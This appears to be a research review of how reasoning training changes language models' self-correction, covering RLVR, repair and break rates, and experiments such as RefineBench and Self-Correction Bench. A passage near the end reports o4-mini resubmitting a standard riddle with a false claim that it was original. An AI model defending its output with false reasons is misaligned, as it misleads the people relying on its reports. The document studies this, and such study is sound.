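# How reasoning training changes language models' willingness to revise their own earlier outputs

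## What it means for a model to revise its own output, and what reasoning training does

People increasingly use large language models to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science, where an answer is right or wrong and the models still make mistakes. Researchers have disputed for several years whether a model can find and fix its own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the models of that time lost accuracy when they rechecked their reasoning with no outside information about whether it was right, a setting they called intrinsic self-correction. Developers have since trained models to write a long chain of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. These reasoning models check their work and change course without being asked. They may do so because they are more willing to give up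 a wrong answer, but they may also settle on an answer as firmly as before, only at a different point, or make fewer mistakes in the first place.

### Earlier text as input

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The text so far is called the prefix, and it includes both the user's question and anything the model has already written.

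The model cannot delete anything from the prefix. If it writes "8 × 7 = 54" in the middle of a calculation, the 54 becomes part of the input to every later token. The model might then carry 54 into the next line, or it might write "Wait" and work out the product again. Both continuations have some probability, and sampling determines which one the model produces. Willingness to revise, in this setting, is therefore the probability that the model's continuation departs from an error in the prefix. Training can change this probability because it changes the network's weights.

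Models tend to make more errors when the prefix already contains errors. According to *Contextual Drag* (2026), reasoning models that are shown a failed attempt tend to make similar mistakes, even when the attempt is labelled incorrect. In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the failed one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in long tasks, where models that answered without a reasoning trace made more mistakes once their history contained mistakes of their own. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, and their accuracy at the hundredth turn held steady even when the whole history was wrong. The two findings need not conflict, because the mistakes in the long tasks came from earlier turns, not from a failed attempt at the same problem the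 model then had to solve.

Revision differs depending on which of three kinds of earlier output the model is reconsidering. The first is a step in the current trace, such as a line of algebra, after which the model has to keep writing because it has not yet reached an answer. The second is a candidate answer, meaning an answer stated inside the trace at which the model could plausibly have stopped. Any reasoning after a candidate answer is therefore a check, and a check that keeps the answer is confirmatory. The third is an answer that the model delivered to the user in a previous turn. The model sees this answer again with a new user message after it, and some chat systems remove the trace that led to it, so the model no longer has the reasoning behind its conclusion.

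A model may revise one of these readily and another hardly at all. Even if it can recognise bad reasoning in one position, it may not recover from it in another. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that large reasoning models identified unhelpful thoughts almost perfectly when asked to judge them, but struggled to recover when experimenters inserted the same thoughts into the models' own traces.

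### How reasoning training works

Developers give models reasoning training in two main ways. One is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if the answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The simpler of the two, R1-Zero, started as a base model with no fine-tuning on worked examples.

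1. The model receives a question with a known answer and writes 16 separate traces, each ending in a final answer. Random sampling makes the traces differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems it runs the code against tests. A further reward covers the format, and nothing in the scoring looks at the quality of the reasoning.
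3. Each trace gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that traces with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. It limits how far a single update can go.

If 4 of the 16 traces for a question end correctly, the average reward, ignoring the format reward, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct trace then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, no trace beats the average, so the question doesn't push the model in either direction. R1-Zero went through 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer over the same period, and Guo and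 colleagues noticed an "aha moment" at which the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them.

The advantage applies to the trace as a whole. A trace that goes straight to the right answer and one that states a wrong candidate answer, backtracks and then reaches the right one both receive a reward of 1, and the same rule makes both more probable. In the second trace, the update favours the tokens of the mistake as well as those of the repair. A trace that finds the right answer and then abandons it receives no reward. RLVR therefore favours repairing mistakes and discourages spoiling correct answers, but it favours a correct first attempt just as much as a repair.

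Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe the same ambiguity in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, where a model makes two separate attempts at each problem. A model can score equally well on the training problems by learning to improve on its first attempt or by learning to make the best possible first attempt and then leaving it unchanged. When they rewarded only single attempts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 52.6% to 61.8% on first attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems, but the trained model scored only 59.4% on second attempts. Because the two attempts are separate outputs, the result does not settle what happens inside one long trace, but it does show that rewarding correct answers does not necessarily produce a model that improves its answers on a second attempt.

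The other route is distillation. A developer collects traces from an existing reasoning model, the teacher, and fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, to predict them token by token. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) explains that developers commonly discard traces whose answers don't match the known solution. Because this filter checks answers, a trace can pass if the teacher made a mistake and then fixed it. The student then learns to write "Wait" where the teacher wrote it. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models from about 800,000 samples of R1's output with no reinforcement learning on the students, and according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Qwen3-8B was also trained without that stage. Developers use distillation because it improves the performance of small models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites DeepSeek's own comparison, in which a distilled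 model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks and a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45.

Much research on revision uses distilled models because they are small and open. These models learn to check their work by imitating a teacher model, so findings about them concern reasoning training in the broad sense and are weaker evidence of what a reward does. R1 itself is a mixed case. Before its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on several thousand traces that annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational first person, and DeepSeek said it preferred traces that included reflection and verification. Guo and colleagues caution that the vivid reasoning style mainly reflects this engineering. R1-Zero is better evidence of what the reward does alone.

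### Repairs, breaks and first attempts

Revision can mend a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and accuracy after revision depends on both. Let p be first-attempt accuracy, the share of problems that the model gets right at first. Let r be the repair rate, the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and b the break rate, the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. Out of N problems, (1 − p)N start wrong, and revision repairs r(1 − p)N of them. The other pN start right, and revision breaks bpN of those. Subtracting the breaks from the repairs and dividing by N gives

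change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pb.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses this formula. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent one in terms of the share of right answers that stay right after revision, which is 1 − b.

Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 70 right. With r = 20%, it repairs 6 of the 30 wrong answers, and with b = 10%, it breaks 7 of the 70 right ones, so it ends with 69 right. If b were 2% instead, it would break an average of 1.4 right answers, for a net gain of 4.6, even with r unchanged.

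Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − p)r > pb, or equivalently r/b > p/(1 − p), where p is the initial accuracy, r is the repair rate and b is the break rate. The repair rate must exceed the break rate at p = 0.5, be more than 9 times as high at p = 0.9, and be more than 99 times as high at p = 0.99. Four of the cases Zhang measured show how much this matters, with ratios calculated from the published counts. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The two Llama models have had no reasoning training, and the other two have.

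| Model and task | p | r | b | r/b | p/(1 − p) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | −0.3 |

The two Llama models corrected wrong answers at the same rate. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as the larger one, but its accuracy still rose 25 points because it had so few right answers to lose. Phi-4-reasoning-plus changed only one in forty of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell slightly. A 1,024-token limit cut off about half of its initial traces, which may have affected these figures. A model this accurate often does better to leave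 its answers alone, so seldom revising them does not show that it is defensive.

Repeated revision leads to the same condition. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the chance of fixing a wrong answer (r) and the chance of breaking a correct one (b) stay constant from round to round, accuracy on a question converges to r/(r + b), regardless of where it started. If the rates in the example above applied to every question in every round, accuracy would fall from 70% towards 67% with the higher break rate and rise towards 91% with the lower one.

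A high repair rate does not by itself show good judgement either. Suppose a model changes a fixed share c of its answers to yes-or-no questions, regardless of whether they are right. Every change to a wrong answer repairs it and every change to a right answer breaks it, so r and b both equal c, and accuracy changes by c(1 − 2p), which is a loss for any model that does better than chance. Real models behave somewhat like this under pressure. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to look for errors, its average repair rate rose from 29% to 49% and its break rate from 9% to 32%.

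Published figures also use different denominators. Kumar and colleagues report that, on a second attempt, untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%. Its first answers were wrong on 47.4% of problems and right on 52.6%, so it had a repair rate of about 10% of wrong answers and a break rate of about 30% of right ones.

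### Persistence, defence and three hypotheses

Yang and colleagues label the case in which a wrong answer stays wrong after revision "stubborn". The word implies a motive, which their counts can't establish, since a model may repeat an answer because the same network produces the same result from nearly the same input. It is better to separate persistence, which is keeping an earlier answer, from defence, which is also giving reasons for it that the evidence does not support. Neither term assumes a motive. A model that has multiplied 17 by 24 and got 398 persists if it rechecks and writes 398 again. It defends the answer if it adds that 398 divided by 24 is exactly 17, which is false. A table of answers is enough to identify persistence, but someone has to read the model's reasons to identify defence.

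Reasoning training might affect revision in three ways. First, it might lower a model's attachment to its earlier outputs. A trained model would then abandon the same wrong step, candidate answer or delivered answer more often than an untrained one, without a matching rise in the break rate. Second, training might change when the model reaches commitment, the state in which further reasoning rarely changes the answer. The model would then revise freely up to some point, perhaps the first candidate answer or the end of the trace, and very little after it. Third, training might only improve first attempts, so that p rises, r and b stay roughly the same, and the model revises less because it has less to revise. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) take a view close to the third in *First Try Matters*.

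These are hard to tell apart. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.9 while r stays at 20%, the contribution of repairs shrinks from 6 points to 2, even though the model handles wrong answers just as it did before. The mistakes that remain after training are also likely to be the harder ones, which would lower the measured repair rate even if the model were no less willing to revise. The most informative experiments therefore give a model the same wrong answer before and after training. Comparisons between finished models do not do this, and Zhang states that including reasoning models in the panel does not isolate a causal effect of their training.

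Different hypotheses may hold on different tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with instruct models, which have had ordinary training to follow instructions. On the MathVista and MMMU benchmarks, the reasoning models made fewer logical failures (32–45% against 53–55%) and recovered from them at about the same rate, much as we would expect if training only improved first attempts. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, they recovered two to three times as often as the instruct models, which fits better with the hypothesis that training makes models less attached to their earlier outputs. On LogiQA2, which the paper classes as a pattern-matching task, the instruct models recovered more often.

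## Experiments that ask a model to check its answer without feedback

The simplest way to test whether a model will give up a wrong answer is to have it answer a question, ask it to criticise its answer, and then have it answer again with the critique in its context. This is called intrinsic self-correction because the model receives only a generic instruction between the two answers, and no feedback. These experiments measure how models revise answers they have already given. Any checking in the reasoning trace before the first answer counts towards that answer.

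### Early claims and the answer key

Several groups reported in 2023 that this procedure worked. Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine has one model write an answer, then comment on it and rewrite it several times. Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion has the model write a reflection on a failed attempt and read it before trying again. Kim and colleagues reported that a similar method, RCI, raised accuracy by about 7% on GSM8K and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

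Huang and colleagues found that the gains from RCI and Reflexion depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The software stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, which is possible only when the correct answer is already known. The model therefore never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, so the break rate b in the formula for the change in accuracy, (1 − p)r − pb, was zero, and revision could not lower accuracy.

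They then ran the procedure with and without the answer key on models of that time, none of which had reasoning training. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and 1,221 questions in CommonSenseQA, and the other models on 200 from each to save money. They also used 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

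| Model and dataset | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
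| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the answer key, every model ended below its first score on every dataset. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-4-Turbo got only two fewer questions right out of 200, while GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. GPT-3.5 must therefore have changed at least about half of its correct answers to wrong ones. By the same calculation, Llama-2 changed at least 30% of its correct answers on GSM8K to wrong ones in one round. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on GSM8K 74.7% of the time, and when it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct one with a wrong one than to fix a mistake.

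Even the gains made with the answer key need careful interpretation on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a procedure that responded to each wrong answer by trying up to two of the other options at random would correct half of the wrong answers. GPT-3.5 with the key corrected about 57% of them, so little of the gain can be credited to the critique.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also suggested that a second look might do harm because the first answer is already the model's best response to the question, and a request for a critique influences what the model writes next without adding any information about the question.

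Revision also takes extra calls to the model, three in total for one round and five for two. Self-consistency could use the same calls to generate several independent answers and pick the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers, using the same number of responses for each. An older version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% on GSM8K with a single answer. Debate raised this to 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while self-consistency raised it to 85.3% and 88.2%. They did not run the matching test for a single model revising its own work, but the older model reached 82.5% using self-consistency with three responses, whereas the newer GPT-3.5 lost 0.8 points after one round of revision, which also takes three calls.

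### The dispute over prompts

The wording of the request might account for some of these losses. Kim and colleagues' instruction was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are problems. In one published example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. After this instruction, it wrote that it had made a mistake and abandoned the right answer. A user who asks "Are you sure?" also hints that the answer is wrong.

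Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, cite Liu and colleagues' *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) for the opposing view. They report that Liu and colleagues found models can improve their answers without feedback if the prompts are fair and the temperature, which controls how randomly the software samples, is zero. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so random sampling alone cannot make a second answer differ from the first.

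The table's figures for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 come from runs at temperature zero, with a prompt that told the model its answer might be either correct or incorrect. Huang and colleagues also tried two other prompts on these models. The mildest asked the model to verify whether its answer was correct and to explain. With that prompt, GPT-4-Turbo finished at 91.0% on GSM8K and 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, each one question below its first score. Llama-2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K and from 64.0% to 43.0% on CommonSenseQA.

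A neutral prompt at zero temperature therefore removed most of the harm for the stronger model and much less for the weaker one, but neither model gained from checking its answers. This is evidence against a general ability to self-correct without feedback under these conditions. It is weaker evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim about particular models and tasks, because 200 questions are too few to distinguish a small loss from a small gain.

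The wording of the first prompt also affects whether revision helps. Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine by having a model write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but their first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them. The model then identified missing concepts in the feedback step, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first answer, and the same revision procedure lowered coverage to 75.1%.

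*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) cites a critical survey by Kamoi and colleagues (2024) among the work suggesting that many reported gains depend on outside signals, such as tests, retrieved documents or explicit flags on errors. A rule that uses the answer key to decide when to stop is also an outside signal, even if the model never sees the key, and so is a requirement that appears only in the feedback prompt.

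### Finding an error and mending it

If the models of 2023 could not correct their own reasoning, they might have been unable to find their mistakes or unable to fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, including sorting words alphabetically and closing a sequence of brackets (the "Dyck languages" task). For each solution, they recorded the first step with a logical error, if there was one. On four of the tasks, people without special expertise identified these steps, and they agreed almost perfectly with one another.

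A model passed an item if it named the exact step containing the mistake, or correctly said that there was no mistake. GPT-4 scored highest, with 52.9% overall when it judged each step separately. PaLM 2, checking its own solutions, scored between 17% and 25% depending on the prompt. The more steps a model judged, the more often it reported a mistake in a solution that had none.

To test mending, Tyen and colleagues gave the location of the error to a program that worked as follows.

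1. The program deletes the mistaken step and everything after it.
2. PaLM 2 writes a new version of that step, with the temperature raised to 1 so that the result can vary. If it produces the same step again, the program samples more versions, up to eight.
3. PaLM 2 completes the solution from the new step.

This procedure corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task, and made at most 11% of right answers wrong. Restarting from a randomly chosen step instead corrected 5% to 22% of wrong answers. Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to self-correction is finding the mistake.

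The experiment is less informative about willingness to revise because the program removed the error from the prefix, so PaLM 2 never had to depart from a mistake that was still there. It often wrote the identical step again, so the program had to keep sampling. PaLM 2 could often reach the right answer once the error was gone, though more than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong.

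Reasoning models do much better at locating errors. In a preliminary experiment for *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the same test on newer models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88.7% on Dyck languages, up from GPT-4's 17.1%, and 64.3% on word sorting, up from GPT-4's 35.0%.

These GPT-4 figures match the results from Tyen and colleagues' least demanding prompt, which showed the model a whole solution and required it to name the step containing the error immediately. The reasoning models wrote a trace first, so the table below adds GPT-4's best score under any of the three prompts that Tyen and colleagues tried. It also includes two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, one with reasoning training (Thinking) and one without (Instruct). All figures are percentages of errors correctly located.

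| Task | GPT-4, whole solution | GPT-4, best prompt | o3 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 44.3 | 88.7 | 15.2 | 38.1 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 82.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 91.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 64.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 |

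With its best prompt, GPT-4 nearly matched o3 at tracking shuffled objects and narrowed the gap on three of the other four tasks. GPT-4 and o3 differ in much besides reasoning training, so the two Qwen models are a closer comparison. The Thinking version did much better than the other on three tasks and about as well on two. Reasoning training thus seems to improve error detection on some tasks, and the general claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors no longer holds. But all these models except PaLM 2 were checking another model's work, and the solutions were short and the problems simple. The models may be worse at finding the errors that remain in their own answers to hard problems.

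### Reasoning models asked to revise a finished answer

Three studies from 2025 found small or uncertain benefits from asking reasoning models to recheck their answers, even though better error detection should make rechecking more useful.

Tie and colleagues built CorrectBench, a benchmark that applies published correction methods to about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Four of the methods use no outside information. They classify only two of the nine models in these runs as reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is a borderline case because it is a general-purpose model into which DeepSeek transferred some of R1's verification behavior.

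The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-V3 initially answered 85.0% of the MATH problems correctly. Its accuracy rose to 86.1% with RCI, but fell to 64.5% with Reflexion, which was run without its tools, and to 72.7% with CoVe, in which the model writes questions about its answer and answers each one separately. Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain little because they already correct themselves while they reason.

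Their figures allow a check on that explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model without reasoning training, had almost the same score before revision. On the six datasets where both models used Self-Refine, Claude's first answers averaged 76.9% and DeepSeek-V3's 76.5%. Self-Refine added an average of 7.1 points for Claude and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V3. A high first score may be enough to limit the gain, regardless of how the model achieved it.

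QwQ-32B gained more, 13.7 points on average, but its first scores were odd. It solved 63% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 74% of the much harder problems in MATH, which suggests that some first answers failed because of something other than bad reasoning, such as their format. Baselines are a problem in other experiments too. GPT-3.5 appears to gain 14 points on GSM8K from RCI, rising from 79.1% to 93.5%. However, the RCI prompt includes an instruction to think step by step and the baseline prompt does not, and that instruction alone raised GPT-3.5's score to 97.4%.

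*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by using harder problems and the same first answer for every condition. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it satisfied all of them. In the unaided condition, the model could revise its answer over up to five turns and decide when to stop. In the guided condition, it was told after each turn which items it had failed. The table gives pass rates in per cent for some of the models, which were among the strongest available in 2025 but no longer are.

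| Model | Reasoning training | First answer | Turn 5, unaided | Turn 5, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 8.3 | 6.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | no | 20.9 | 19.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | yes | 16.0 | 17.4 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| o1 | yes | 18.5 | 18.3 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | yes | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

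Unaided revision changed every model's pass rate by less than three points. By a count of the published results, 12 of the 21 reasoning models ended above their first score, compared with 2 of the 13 others. Of the two Qwen versions, one gained 1.4 points and the other lost 1.6. This is some evidence that reasoning training improves the balance between wrong answers fixed and correct answers broken, but a net change cannot show whether a model fixes more answers or only breaks fewer. The 1.4-point gain is also small, at 14 problems out of 1,000.

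Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's traces became 69.7% shorter after the first turn, and words that signal checking and correction became much rarer in them. By the third turn, R1 was mostly confirming that its previous answer was consistent. From the first turn to the second, 42.7% of cases stayed right, 53.3% stayed wrong, 2.6% went from right to wrong and 1.4% went from wrong to right. (These appear to be counts of checklist items, as R1 passed only 8% of whole problems.) R1 therefore repaired about 2.6% of the cases it had got wrong and broke 5.7% of those it had got right. Between the second and third turns, these rates rose to about 14% and 43%, so R1 could change its answers a good deal, but it mostly made them worse.

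Weatherhead and colleagues chose a task with no single correct answer. They asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. A valid item needed such an answer as well as one right answer, and could not copy a published item. Each of 64 sessions began with four items. Three of the eight models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the items in every session, so they sometimes judged their own work. The model under test then explained why the rejected items had failed, wrote itself advice, and tried again. The model knew which items had failed, so this is not intrinsic self-correction in the strict sense. Valid items were also left unchanged, so revision could not lower the score, as with the answer key.

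The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. This means about 27% of the rejected items were repaired, not far above the 23% that passed at the first attempt. Of the new attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the original, compared with the 75% expected if the type of failure were random. Asking only for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Weatherhead and colleagues infer that much of the gain came from having another try. The results are somewhat uncertain because the automatic markers agreed only moderately with human ones.

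They also report that reflection raised the share of valid items less for the five reasoning models (by 0.036 on average) than for the other three (by 0.111). These averages do not match their results for individual models, which give an average gain of about 0.216 for both groups. The individual results support the finding that reasoning models had no advantage on this task, but not the claim that they did worse.

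### What a small gain can mean

If a model's answers barely improve when it checks them, it may be unwilling to change them, it may be unable to find the errors, or it may have already corrected, during its first reasoning trace, all the errors it can find.

The guided results in RefineBench suggest that models fail to identify what needs changing, rather than being generally unwilling to revise. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 8% to 91% when told which checklist items it had failed. Lee and colleagues also gave models the complete checklist without saying which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, compared with 31.3% without the checklist, and Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. When models received feedback on only half of the items, they corrected those and had difficulty with the rest.

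A model can fail in this way without having overlooked an error. Lee and colleagues derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so some items may describe points that a marker expected but the question did not ask for. A model that left out such a point would not discover the omission by rereading its work. As with Self-Refine's list of concepts, part of the improvement may come from a fuller description of the task.

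Pointing out an error also does not always help. In the test-writing task, models repeated the same kind of fault even when the rejected items were identified to them. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, proposed a riddle about lily pads doubling in area and reasoned that it was not part of any Cognitive Reflection Test, although it is one of the standard items. When asked to try again, it justified the riddle a second time and resubmitted it. This fits the definition of defence because the model gave a false reason for keeping its choice, but it is a single example. The cause may have been missing or unused knowledge rather than attachment to the earlier output.

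The idea that the model has already done its checking is harder to test. Even the best model in RefineBench failed seven problems in ten at its first attempt, so there were still errors to fix. These may be errors the model cannot detect, in which case a second check by the same model would usually miss them too. R1's shorter second traces are consistent with this explanation, but they are equally consistent with a model that has settled on its answer and checks it only superficially. Both explanations would produce the same pass rates.

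To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to know whether the critique identified the error. If it did and the model still kept its answer, the model persisted despite detecting the error; otherwise, it failed to detect it. The experimenter could also vary the length of the first trace. If a second look helps much more after a short trace than after a long one, the long trace probably already included the same checking. Lee and colleagues did something close to this when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning raised its scores, but the gain from one turn to the next stayed small at every length. If earlier checking were the main reason for the small gains, one would expect larger gains after shorter reasoning.

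## Experiments that change who appears to have written the earlier answer

When a model keeps a wrong answer, experimenters can test whether it could have recognised the mistake by showing it the same mistake in its own earlier output and in text from someone else. If the model corrects only the other person's text, it knows enough to recognise the mistake, and something about the mistake being in its own output must explain why it didn't correct it there.

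Experimenters can change who appears to have written an answer because a language model has no separate memory of what it wrote. Chat software marks each part of the conversation as the user's turn or the model's turn, and the network receives these marks as input along with the words. An experimenter can write a mistake into the model's turn and have the model continue from there. The network then does the same computation as if it had sampled those exact words itself.

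### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made this comparison with 14 open models that answered without a reasoning trace. The errors came from three datasets.

- SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions with slightly wrong answers, such as that 1 + 1 is 3 or that C comes straight after A.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 solutions to GSM8K word problems. GPT-4.1 wrote a mistake into each one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer.
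- PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to more complex mathematics problems, with mistakes that language models had actually made.

In the internal condition, the error stood in the model's turn and the model continued that turn. In the external condition, the same error stood in the user's message and the model began a new reply. The blind-spot rate compares how often the model reached the right answer in each:

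blind-spot rate = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own turn and 65.2% of the time when it was in the user's message. Its blind-spot rate was therefore 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97%. A rate of zero means that the position of the error makes no difference, and a negative rate means that the model does better when the error is in its own turn. (If a model never corrects the user's version, Tsui sets the rate to zero.)

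The average rate was 64.5%. The table shows the models' average percentage accuracy in each condition. In the third, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Because the rate is a ratio, it can be high even when a model corrects few errors in either position. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 89% on PRM800K-SC comes from accuracies of 2.0% and 18.1%. Accuracy also varied widely between models when the error was in their own turn. Llama-4-Scout answered 97.6% of the trivial questions correctly, while two of the Qwen3 models answered 0.4% correctly.

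Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. So the models could correct most of these errors within their own turn, but they rarely started to. On longer reasoning traces, though, adding "Wait" does not reliably help a model recover from a bad opening.

Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test roughly measures the repair rate but not the break rate. A model that rejected whatever came before the word "Wait" would score very well. Earlier experiments show that telling models to find problems in an answer can easily make them abandon right answers too. To learn whether "Wait" improves a model's judgement, an experimenter would also have to add it after correct solutions and count how many the model changed to wrong ones.

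### What changes with reasoning training

Reasoning models showed a small, sometimes negative, blind spot in the same test. Tsui also compared several of them with counterparts that answered without a reasoning trace. The figures below are average accuracies, in per cent, over the three datasets when the error was in the model's own turn.

| Model without a trace | Its accuracy | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart | Its accuracy |
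|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7 | 90.2 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 11.7 | 86.8 | Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 4.5 | 79.3 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning off | 10.4 | 86.0 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning on | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning off | 32.8 | 85.6 | Qwen3-235B-A22B, reasoning on | 87.6 |

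The Qwen3 rows are the most informative because each compares the same weights with the reasoning trace switched on and off through the chat template, which formats the conversation for the model. With reasoning off, these four models averaged 15%, compared with 35% for the other ten models in the main test. Tsui's 64.5% average therefore includes four models that had already had reasoning training.

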